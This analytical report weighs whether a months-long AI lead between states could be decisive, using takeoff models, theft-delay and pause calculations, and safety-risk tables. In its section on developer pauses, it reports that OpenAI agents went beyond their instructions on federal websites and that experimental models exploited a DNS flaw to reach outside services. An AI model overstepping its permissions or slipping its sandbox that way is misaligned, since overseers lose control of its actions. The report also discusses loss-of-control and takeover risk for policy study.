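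## When could a lead of a few months decide the outcome?

A lead of a few months could decide a contest between states only if AI progress became so fast that those months brought advances that would normally take many years. The leader would also have to make its advantage permanent before its rival caught up. AI research has sped up, but nobody has shown that a leading state could make its advantage permanent in that time. Even a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

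### What "decisive" means

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace (2014) summarizes in *Superintelligence 7* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whoever had it could form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. This standard is so high that a state would not meet it just by reading its rival's secret files or winning a regional war.

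Bostrom observes that leading technology projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Whether such a lead is enough to decide the outcome depends on the speed of takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his three categories: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

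If a follower is three months behind and takeoff lasts three days, the leader finishes before the follower has begun. If takeoff lasts 30 years, the follower is 99 per cent of the way through when the leader finishes, and the lead hardly matters. Most current forecasts of a rapid takeoff put its length at months or a few years, so whether a three-month lead decides the outcome depends on how progress is spread over that time.

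Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Bostrom in a note that Grace published with the summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners sell them and because a small group that keeps a technology to itself does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely.

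That figure is for a small team, and a state starts from a much stronger position. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its output to match all other countries combined, if theirs didn't grow. Christiano's point about coalitions still applies to states, because countries that fear the leader can pool their technology.

### The American nuclear monopoly

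The United States tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. Shulman (2011) points out that Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. He argues that if AI greatly sped up progress, gaps this long would let the leader secure a lasting monopoly far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly.

Soviet spies shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history on a company blog, reports that historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. By that estimate, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage, instead of four. The estimate is rough because no one can know how long the Soviet project would have taken without spies.

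The spies saved no more than that partly because of how the Soviet Union used their information. The historian David Holloway found that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and let them do the research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). He also found that the Soviet leaders felt no urgency, although they knew a good deal about the American project. A KGB officer blamed this on the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief.

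The project was also short of uranium. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union had no significant infrastructure for extracting the ore and had located no promising deposits, according to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*. Stolen designs could not solve that problem. By the Soviets' own account, uranium captured around the end of the war saved them at least a year, about as much as the spies did.

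Stolen weights would be more useful than stolen bomb designs, because a thief can run a finished model without repeating the research. The supply of chips limits the thief, much as the supply of uranium limited the Soviet Union. Like the Soviet leaders, who hesitated, a thief may also leave what it has stolen unused for a time, and delaying the theft during that time would not set the thief back.

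According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Americans seriously discussed using the United States' four-year nuclear monopoly to build up the arsenal and then threaten or carry out a nuclear attack. The mathematician John von Neumann was among those who favoured an early strike. The government instead proposed placing nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

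It is hard to tell whether the United States could not dominate the world or chose not to. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers attribute American restraint to ethical and political constraints. But the early bombs were few, and small by later standards. A commenter on Grace's post noted that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

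The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that preventive war against the Soviet Union had become impossible by 1953, because the Soviets could by then retaliate effectively.

The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that decisions about diplomacy, military deployments and demobilization depended on the expected length of the monopoly. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, which was almost four years too late.

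### How acceleration changes the worth of a month

If a four-year lead was not decisive in the 1940s, a lead of a few months can be decisive only if much more happens in that time. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, tried to work out how much more. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

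If progress were ten times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only slightly, so a leader might keep a lead of that length. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

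Kokotajlo later added that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the probability it gave deserves little weight. His arithmetic is still a useful test. For a three-month lead to be worth 30 years of normal progress, progress would have to be 120 times as fast as normal.

Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, have considered smaller accelerations. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a century of technological progress within a decade, and warns that institutions would have to respond far faster than they were designed to. Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software in a self-reinforcing loop without needing more chips. They guessed that it had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20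 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

| Speed of progress | Where the figure comes from | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | METR's central estimate for AI progress since October 2025 | 6 months |
| 3 times | Davidson and Houlden, about 60% likely or more | 9 months |
| 10 times | Forethought's century in a decade | 2.5 years |
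| 100 times | Kokotajlo's upper assumption | 25 years |

Only the METR row is a measurement, and it has a wide margin of error. The others come from models or assumptions. Davidson and Houlden use recent AI progress as the baseline, while Forethought and Kokotajlo use progress in technology generally. Ten years of progress in AI software does not imply ten years of progress in submarines, because factories and weapons tests do not speed up at the same rate as software.

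### A takeoff that is slow until the end

Progress can be much faster at some points in a takeoff than the average speed suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff that begins with an AI system able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of that capability range and about three to cover the second.

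The acceleration has two causes. Computing power doubles every six months, and because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, this alone doubles the speed of research every year. Better models also make research more productive, so that by the end it is ten times as fast with the same computing power. Together, they make research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

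Gan's equations give the following formula for the share of the range, *F*, that the leader has covered after *t* months:

F = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

The table uses the formula to compare two thieves who have standing access to the leader's systems and do no research themselves. One gets each new model a month after the leader has it, while better security makes the other wait four months. The figures show how much of the range each thief's best model has covered.

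| Months into takeoff | Leader | Thief with a one-month delay | Thief with a four-month delay | Effect of the extra three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| 9 | 18% | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| 12 | 29% | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| 15 | 49% | 41% | 25% | 16 points |
| 18 | 100% | 75% | 41% | 34 points |

The same three months of extra delay deprive the thief of almost seven times as much capability at the end as in month 6. But the slower thief still gets the final model four months after the leader, so the lead decides the outcome only if the leader can do something irreversible in those four months.

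A thief can also use a stolen model for its own research. Suppose it has half the leader's computing power, steals one model and then follows the same equations. If it steals the first model on the first day, it completes the takeoff in month 22. If better security delays that theft by three months, the thief finishes less than a month later, in month 23, because research in the first few months is slow anyway.

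If the thief instead steals the leader's month-15 model as soon as it exists, the thief finishes in month 19. If the thief gets the model three months later, it finishes between months 21 and 22, more than two months later than it otherwise would. These figures are based on the assumption that the thief makes no progress while it waits, so they probably overstate the setback.

This scenario is not a forecast. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the two sources are not independent evidence. The capability range has no natural unit, so half of the range need not be half of what matters in a war. An ability that decides the contest might also appear well before the end of the range.

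### A theft in two accounts of takeoff

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, China steals both American research methods and finished model weights. The theft keeps China competitive, but China remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less computing power.

The project nevertheless says a gap of this size could have enormous effects. If near-term AI progress determines the future, it argues, small differences in how strictly the United States enforces its chip controls could decide which country dominates. If the rapid phase comes only in the 2030s, the project expects China to be in a strong position, because China may be making its own advanced chips by then.

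Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, presents theft as more dangerous. It argues that a state that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might even reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions than the United States.

The two accounts differ mainly over computing power. Aschenbrenner expected that China could build enough chips and power stations to compete. Later evidence favours the AI Futures Project on chips, because China still has far fewer than the United States. But if China pooled its chips in one project with half the leading American developer's computing power, in Gan's model that project would be only months behind after an early theft. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 33 months to complete the takeoff instead of 22.

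### Turning a lead into control

Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it might separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones. He also thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

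The comparison is imperfect because the coalition already had its missiles, sensors and tanks in the desert, whereas a state with a better AI model at first has only better designs and plans. It still has to build and test the weapons. Hacking is the main exception, and Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces before anyone had deployed the AI widely.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and much better missile defence. Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt this in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, pointing out that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so AI-directed hacking could not easily disable them.

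A first strike would need to be almost perfect. If a rival has 500 warheads and the strike destroys 99 per cent of them, the remaining five could still destroy several cities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that most leaders would not attack unless they were completely certain of success, and that AI cannot give them this certainty. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether human-level AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people.

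A visible lead could also endanger the leader. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it expected its rival to neutralise its defences soon. A longer theft delay could then raise the risk of war, because the lagging state would have no quick way to restore the balance except by attacking. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger lead always makes the leader safer.

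### The case that a few months hardly count

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that military competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line. They say the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. This is close to Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage, so they disagree with people who expect a decisive lead more about whether any government could or should do these things than about what winning would require.

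Their other main argument is that AI knowledge spreads to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model secret, but rivals had their own within months because the release showed them that the approach worked. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

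Some technologies have leaked much less. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. If computing power becomes the main constraint on AI research, a lead in AI may become more like a lead in chips than a lead in published ideas.

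Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI might produce a durable lead, but only if its progress is exponential, which they doubt because most technologies have diminishing returns. This condition seems too strict. In Gan's model, progress accelerates for only 18 months, and the leader is briefly far ahead, though the follower can eventually reach the same point. That brief lead could decide the outcome if the leader was able and willing to use it before the follower caught up.

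A separate objection is that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues, as summarised in a student reading group's notes (*CAIAC Papers Week 8*, 2025), that progress may be more incremental than exponential forecasts suggest and that real-world deployment takes a long time. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about past industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gained most was the one that spread a general-purpose technology throughout its economy, which was not always the one that led in inventing it.

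Suppose the leader's army needs 24 months to put a new model into service and the thief's army needs 12. If the thief gets the weights three months after the leader does, its army will have the model in service at month 15, nine months before the leader's army. Speeding up adoption would help the leader far more than delaying the theft by another month or two.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy that China may be relying on, in which it accepts models one to two years behind America's and tries to win by building them into robots, drones and factories sooner. This is a sensible plan if AI remains an ordinary technology. But if American models became superintelligent during those one to two years, an advantage in drones would matter much less.

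The argument from slow adoption is persuasive for armies, hospitals and factories but weaker for AI research, because a developer can use its new model the day it is finished, without persuading anyone else to adopt it. Research could therefore accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed. But the leader would then have a large advantage in models and a much smaller one in deployed weapons, and only weapons or hacking could force a rival to submit.

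### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China in AI by "at least several months", and argued for extending the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its favourable scenario, China waits until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. The United States and its allies use this time to set the rules for AI and strengthen their defences, and their advantage deters aggression.

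A developer with more chips has the computing power to run more experiments and find better methods, and its models then help build their successors. Anthropic thinks this turns an advantage in chips into a durable lead in AI. The company would profit from the policies it proposes, which include tighter controls on its Chinese competitors and government support for exports of American AI.

Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It does not claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be decisive in Bostrom's sense. Its case for a longer lead is therefore compatible with much of what Arbel and Tokson say, although they think the benefits of leading are smaller and more temporary than Anthropic does.

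In a takeoff like Gan's, a follower three months behind has covered 49 per cent of the range when the leader finishes, while one 12 months behind has covered 10 per cent. A lead of a year would therefore be much more likely to decide the outcome than one of a few months, and would give the leader longer to act.

The proposed lead also depends on protecting the weights, although Anthropic's recommendations concentrate on chips, distillation and exports. If American models were 18 months ahead but a thief with ongoing access got each one after a month, the real lead in models would be one month. Each additional month of delay, up to 18 months, would then be useful, whereas today only the first four to seven are.

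### The conditions that must hold together

A delay of a few months can be decisive only if several things are true at once. The table shows the evidence for each as of December 2026.

| Condition | Present evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes research many times faster | The pace has roughly doubled, but the best public models probably cannot fully automate AI research |
| The thief has no other quick way to get a similar model | Followers are four to seven months behind, and distillation and leaks help them |
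| The thief has enough chips to use the model on a large scale | China has far fewer than the United States, but could pool them in one project |
| The delay comes during the fastest phase | Nobody can reliably identify this phase in advance |
| The leader can make its advantage permanent within the delay | Nobody has demonstrated this, and many nuclear forces would be hard to disable |
| The leader is willing to do so | The United States held back from 1945 to 1949 |

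If each condition had a 50 per cent chance of holding and none depended on the others, the chance of all six holding would be less than 2 per cent. The true figure could be higher because the conditions are linked. For example, very fast research would make followers' own models less adequate as substitutes and might produce the weapons a leader would need. On present evidence the fifth condition is the most doubtful, since even a leader with a far better model than its rival's would have to overcome weapons that already exist and work without AI.

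Waiting for clear signs of the fastest phase before strengthening security would be especially risky, because the second half of the range takes only about three months on Gan's path.

The last two conditions apply differently if the danger is that the thief will overtake the leader. A restrained leader might never use a decisive advantage, but it could not count on the thief to show the same restraint. In the calculation from Gan's equations, a thief with half the leader's computing power who immediately steals the leader's month-15 model finishes about a month after the leader, so the thief wins if the leader is delayed by more than that. If the theft takes three months longer, the leader can be delayed by about three and a half months and still finish first.

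## What is a lead worth if it is spent on safety?

A developer six months ahead of its closest foreign rival could perhaps spend a year making its models safer, rather than more capable, before the rival caught up. But if the rival can steal the developer's best model within a month, the developer would have only about a month for this work.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites time to manage risks and more leverage in international negotiations as reasons to extend the American lead over China.

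A lead improves safety only if researchers can make good use of the time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about such behaviour from them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks today's models are different. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

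### How long a leader can stop

Gan's model of a takeoff includes a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If *a* is its monthly progress from its own research, *G* is the gap and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then:

follower's speed = a + δG

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this speed. The follower's own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever remains, so it contributes less and less. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after *t* months is:

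G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its speed was a + δG₀, and the lead was the time it needed to cover the gap at that speed:

lead = G₀/(a + δG₀)

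Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves only *u*:

catch-up time/lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

If a follower learns nothing from the leader, *u* is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio is about 1.4 when diffusion and research contribute equally, and about 3 when diffusion contributes 16 times as much as research.

Gan took the inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. At that value, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress and closes 13 per cent of the gap each month. In the table, one unit is a month of progress at the leader's old pace.

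| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress from its own research | Follower's monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

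The 80 per cent figure is calculated from the estimate of a year, which is a judgement, and nobody has measured the share itself. It is also sensitive to the length of the lead. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight. The calculation also assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a steady pace. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, but diffusion's initial share is almost the same, at 81 per cent.

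### What a pause does to the risk

Gan also calculates the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The risk in any month depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how much developers have learned about safety. At full speed, the leader spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research, and a year of this cuts the risk at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A leader that pauses no longer needs the half of its computing power that it was using to improve its models, and can add it to safety research. By Gan's formulas, a year of research on that scale cuts the later risk to about 11 per cent of what it would have been.

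| What the two countries do | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and uses its chips to serve customers | 71% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. They depend mainly on an assumed 75 per cent risk for a single country at full speed, a figure the AI Futures Project used "for the sake of example". If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best pause would leave the risk at 49 per cent.

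In the table, a year's pause lowers the risk by 51 points if the developer does extra safety research during it, but by only nine if it doesn't. A lead therefore does little for safety if the developer uses the time to sell more of its existing models.

The fall to 29 per cent also depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, for instance because that country can then prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the follower instead completes its own less careful programme, the risk is 99 per cent when both race and 94 per cent when the leader pauses, and one country's caution achieves little however long its lead.

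### What theft does to a pause

Gan does not model theft, so this is an inference from the equations. A thief that copies the leader's best model reduces the gap to zero in one step. With no gap, *u* and the catch-up time are both zero. The leader, which was six months ahead, loses the twelve months for which it could have stopped.

If the theft takes *d* months, the leader can pause for *d* months or for the catch-up time, whichever is shorter. Each month of theft delay therefore allows one more month of pause, up to twelve. If the leader keeps advancing, delay stops being useful after four to seven months, because the follower has a substitute by then. If the leader pauses, the follower has nothing new to learn from and takes longer to get a substitute, so a longer delay is still useful.

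But a thief who caught up with the leader would not necessarily win. If the thief had fewer chips, it would improve the stolen model more slowly than the leader could, so the leader might be able to pause, let the thief move ahead for a while, and still complete the takeoff first. The table applies Gan's equations to an immediate theft and shows how long the leader could then pause.

| Thief's computing power | Thief steals the model that starts the takeoff | Thief steals the leader's month-15 model |
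|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 10 months | 1 month |
| A tenth of the leader's | 28 months | 6 months |

An early theft by a thief short of chips leaves plenty of time to pause for safety work, but a late theft by a well-equipped thief leaves only about a month. Delaying the late theft by three months would lengthen the possible pause to about four months.

For much of the 28 months, however, the thief would have the most capable models in the world and could use them for hacking or weapons. It would also be going through its own takeoff, and Gan assumes that it would learn about safety only half as fast as the leader. The pause would make the leader's models safer without doing the same for the thief's.

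Poor security can also be a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies race to superhuman AI with their present security, China could get the same abilities right after they do. Slowing down while rushing to improve security might produce a larger lead.

Whether a company gains by pausing to improve its security depends on how long the work takes and how fast the thief improves what it has stolen. Suppose each theft now takes a month. A company that keeps developing its models is never more than about a month ahead of the thief. If it pauses for three months, it loses that lead, because the thief has its best model after a month and can spend the other two improving it. But if the new security makes each theft take four months, the company can then build a lead of up to four months, provided it advances faster than the thief. If the security work takes nine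 months, the thief has eight months to move ahead before the company restarts.

Theft also affects when it is best to slow down. The AI Futures Project generally prefers slowing down late in a takeoff, when the risk is highest and the models are good enough to help with safety research. But it accepts that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, spending more time at lower levels of ability might be better, because there is less for competitors to take. Gan's results support this. A monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader mostly near the end, raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent because the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff, with 5 per cent of computing power spent on research into better models and 25 per cent on safety, lowers the risk to 41 per cent.

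### How much time safety work needs

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they provide.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
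| C | A leading company, which uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unwilling | Hardly any lead, and limited computing power |

Delaying theft by a few months matters most for Plan C, which aims to hand safety work over quickly to AI systems that are trustworthy enough to continue it, even if the handover is "janky". A company that loses its model after one month has less time than the shortest version of this plan requires. If better security delays the theft by another three months, the company has four months, which is well within the range the plan requires.

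Plan B requires more than secure weights, because a follower would catch up with a halted leader in about a year even without stealing anything. A lead of two or three years would also require limits on the follower's chips or on what it learns from the leader. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. With that much extra time to pause, the risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

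Under Plan D, a theft delay does little for safety because the company would not use the extra time for safety work. Greenblatt's ranges are judgements about what each plan would need, and nobody has measured how much safer each month of work makes a model.

### What developers have done with their time

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first slowdown followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run and a significant amount of other work with Astra were still on hold.

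OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to monitor its models more closely. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, and that experimental models had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. The pause therefore probably began around 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it.

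The two pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead. They show that a leading company will give up some time when it has a concrete reason. But OpenAI was reacting to incidents rather than following a plan for using its lead, and it continued some of its research during the first pause.

Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued in a risk report that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, Amodei called for slower progress, though not a halt to training, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development entirely.

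OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their caution depend on their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Anthropic has similarly refused to commit unilaterally to its full list of safety measures.

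OpenAI's clause applies to releases, so a state that stole a model and kept it secret would not trigger the clause. If a thief published the weights without safeguards, that might give American companies a reason to relax their own safeguards.

### Would the leader use the time to go faster?

A company that keeps its lead may never use it for safety research. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can regulate itself while a handful of companies race for customers and investors, and points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

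Politicians can treat a lead as a reason not to slow down. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because others wanted to stop its progress when it was "leading China by a lot". People who argue for spending a lead on safety draw the opposite conclusion, that a country far ahead can slow down without falling behind.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of restraint, because the company visibly gave something up by pausing.

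A more basic difficulty is that several American companies share the lead over China, and they are only weeks apart. If Anthropic stops for six months, China may still be behind at the end, but OpenAI and Google will be far ahead. Securing the weights against China doesn't change this. A company can use the national lead for safety without losing its own position only if its domestic competitors slow down too.

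Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring every American frontier developer to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Neither proposal is law, so although a longer delay before a theft gives the United States the option to spend more time on safety, no single company can fully use that option today.

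This lowers the value of the delay but does not remove it. Suppose the leader has a one-in-four chance of spending a full year's pause on safety research. With Gan's illustrative figures, protecting that possibility would reduce the risk by about 13 points on average, instead of 51. However, a leader that uses its lead to speed up may make the danger arrive sooner, and the follower will learn from its progress.

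### Could a protected lead provoke a rival?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China might attack first, which is the danger Arbel and Tokson describe. If it could neither steal nor match American models, it might also take more risks with its own AI to catch up. China would have little reason to be reassured by an American pause, since the United States would keep adding chips and could restart whenever it liked.

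A leader could use its time to seek an agreement to slow or pause AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In September, while the United States was clearly ahead, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, so a lead does not rule out cooperation. But sharing information is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to pause.

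A gap can even make a mutual pause easier to keep. Each side needs time to notice and answer a secret restart by the other, and a follower that restarts must close the gap before it gets ahead. Closing it takes less time as computing power grows during the pause. In Gan's example, which starts with a six-month gap, both countries gain from the agreement until about month 19. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits to them.

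If two sides are equal and either could gain a decisive advantage just by passing the other's frozen models, a side that cheats on an agreement to pause would gain that advantage at once, and no amount of monitoring would be enough. A theft that made the sides equal could therefore undermine an agreement as well as a unilateral pause. If a cheat instead needed a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, an agreement between equals could last until about month 12.

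A larger lead doesn't always help, because the follower must also want the agreement. In Gan's main example, each country would have half of the control over the outcome if they raced. If the leader could expect 60 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last only until about month 3. The values behind these dates are invented, but protecting the weights does have conflicting effects. It gives the leader more warning of a secret restart, but a leader who looks likely to win anyway has less to offer a rival in return for stopping.

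## How can the value of a delay be calculated?

If the harm is ongoing, the value of a delay is the harm an adversary would do with the model each month, multiplied by the number of months the delay postpones the adversary's access to the capability. That number is usually much smaller than the delay to the theft, because the adversary may find a substitute first. For example, if better security doubles the average time to theft from six months to twelve, an adversary who would find a substitute in four months on average gets the capability only about 18 days later.

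Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what delaying the theft of AI weights is worth, though two works come close. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) values stolen weights at what the thief saves by not training an equally good model. It says this cost falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a three-month delay removes 29 per cent of the value, or $59 million for a model that would have cost $200 million to train. But this figure measures only the thief's savings, and the damage from an attack on a power grid, for example, has little to do with the cost of training the model that planned it.

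Gan measures risk instead of money. In Gan's analysis, halving the diffusion of knowledge lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 11 points. About four of those points come from keeping the follower further behind during a 12-month pause, and about seven come from being able to pause for longer. Gan leaves out the cost of slowing diffusion, so the result doesn't show whether doing so would be worthwhile.

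### The inputs

A simple calculation needs five inputs.

| Input | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of theft | r | 1 divided by the average number of months to a theft |
| Rate of substitution | s | 1 divided by the average number of months to a substitute |
| Monthly harm | h | Damage per month once the adversary has the capability |
| Deadline | D | Months until defences are ready and the capability stops being harmful |
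| Cost | C | Money spent on extra security, plus the value of lost research |

All times run from the end of the model's training. If the rate of theft is constant, the chance of theft in the coming month is the same however long the weights have been safe. If theft takes six months on average, the thief has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in the first month, and the weights have a 37 per cent chance of still being safe after six.

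Security standards seldom include a rate of theft, but one standard can be converted into a rate. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, adds a time limit to RAND's security levels. A developer meets a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the corresponding attackers from stealing its weights in under two months. If the rate is constant, this means a 2.5 per cent chance of theft each month and an average of 39 months until theft. Even at level 5, a top-priority state operation would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding within two years. By the same conversion, an average of six months until theft means a 72 per cent chance of preventing theft for two months, and an average of 12 months means an 85 per cent chance.

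### Whichever route comes first

The adversary gains the capability by theft or through a substitute, whichever comes first. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. The chance that no theft has happened after *t* months is e^(−rt), and the chance that no substitute has arrived is e^(−st). If the two are independent, the chance that the adversary still has neither is the product:

e^(−rt) × e^(−st) = e^(−(r + s)t)

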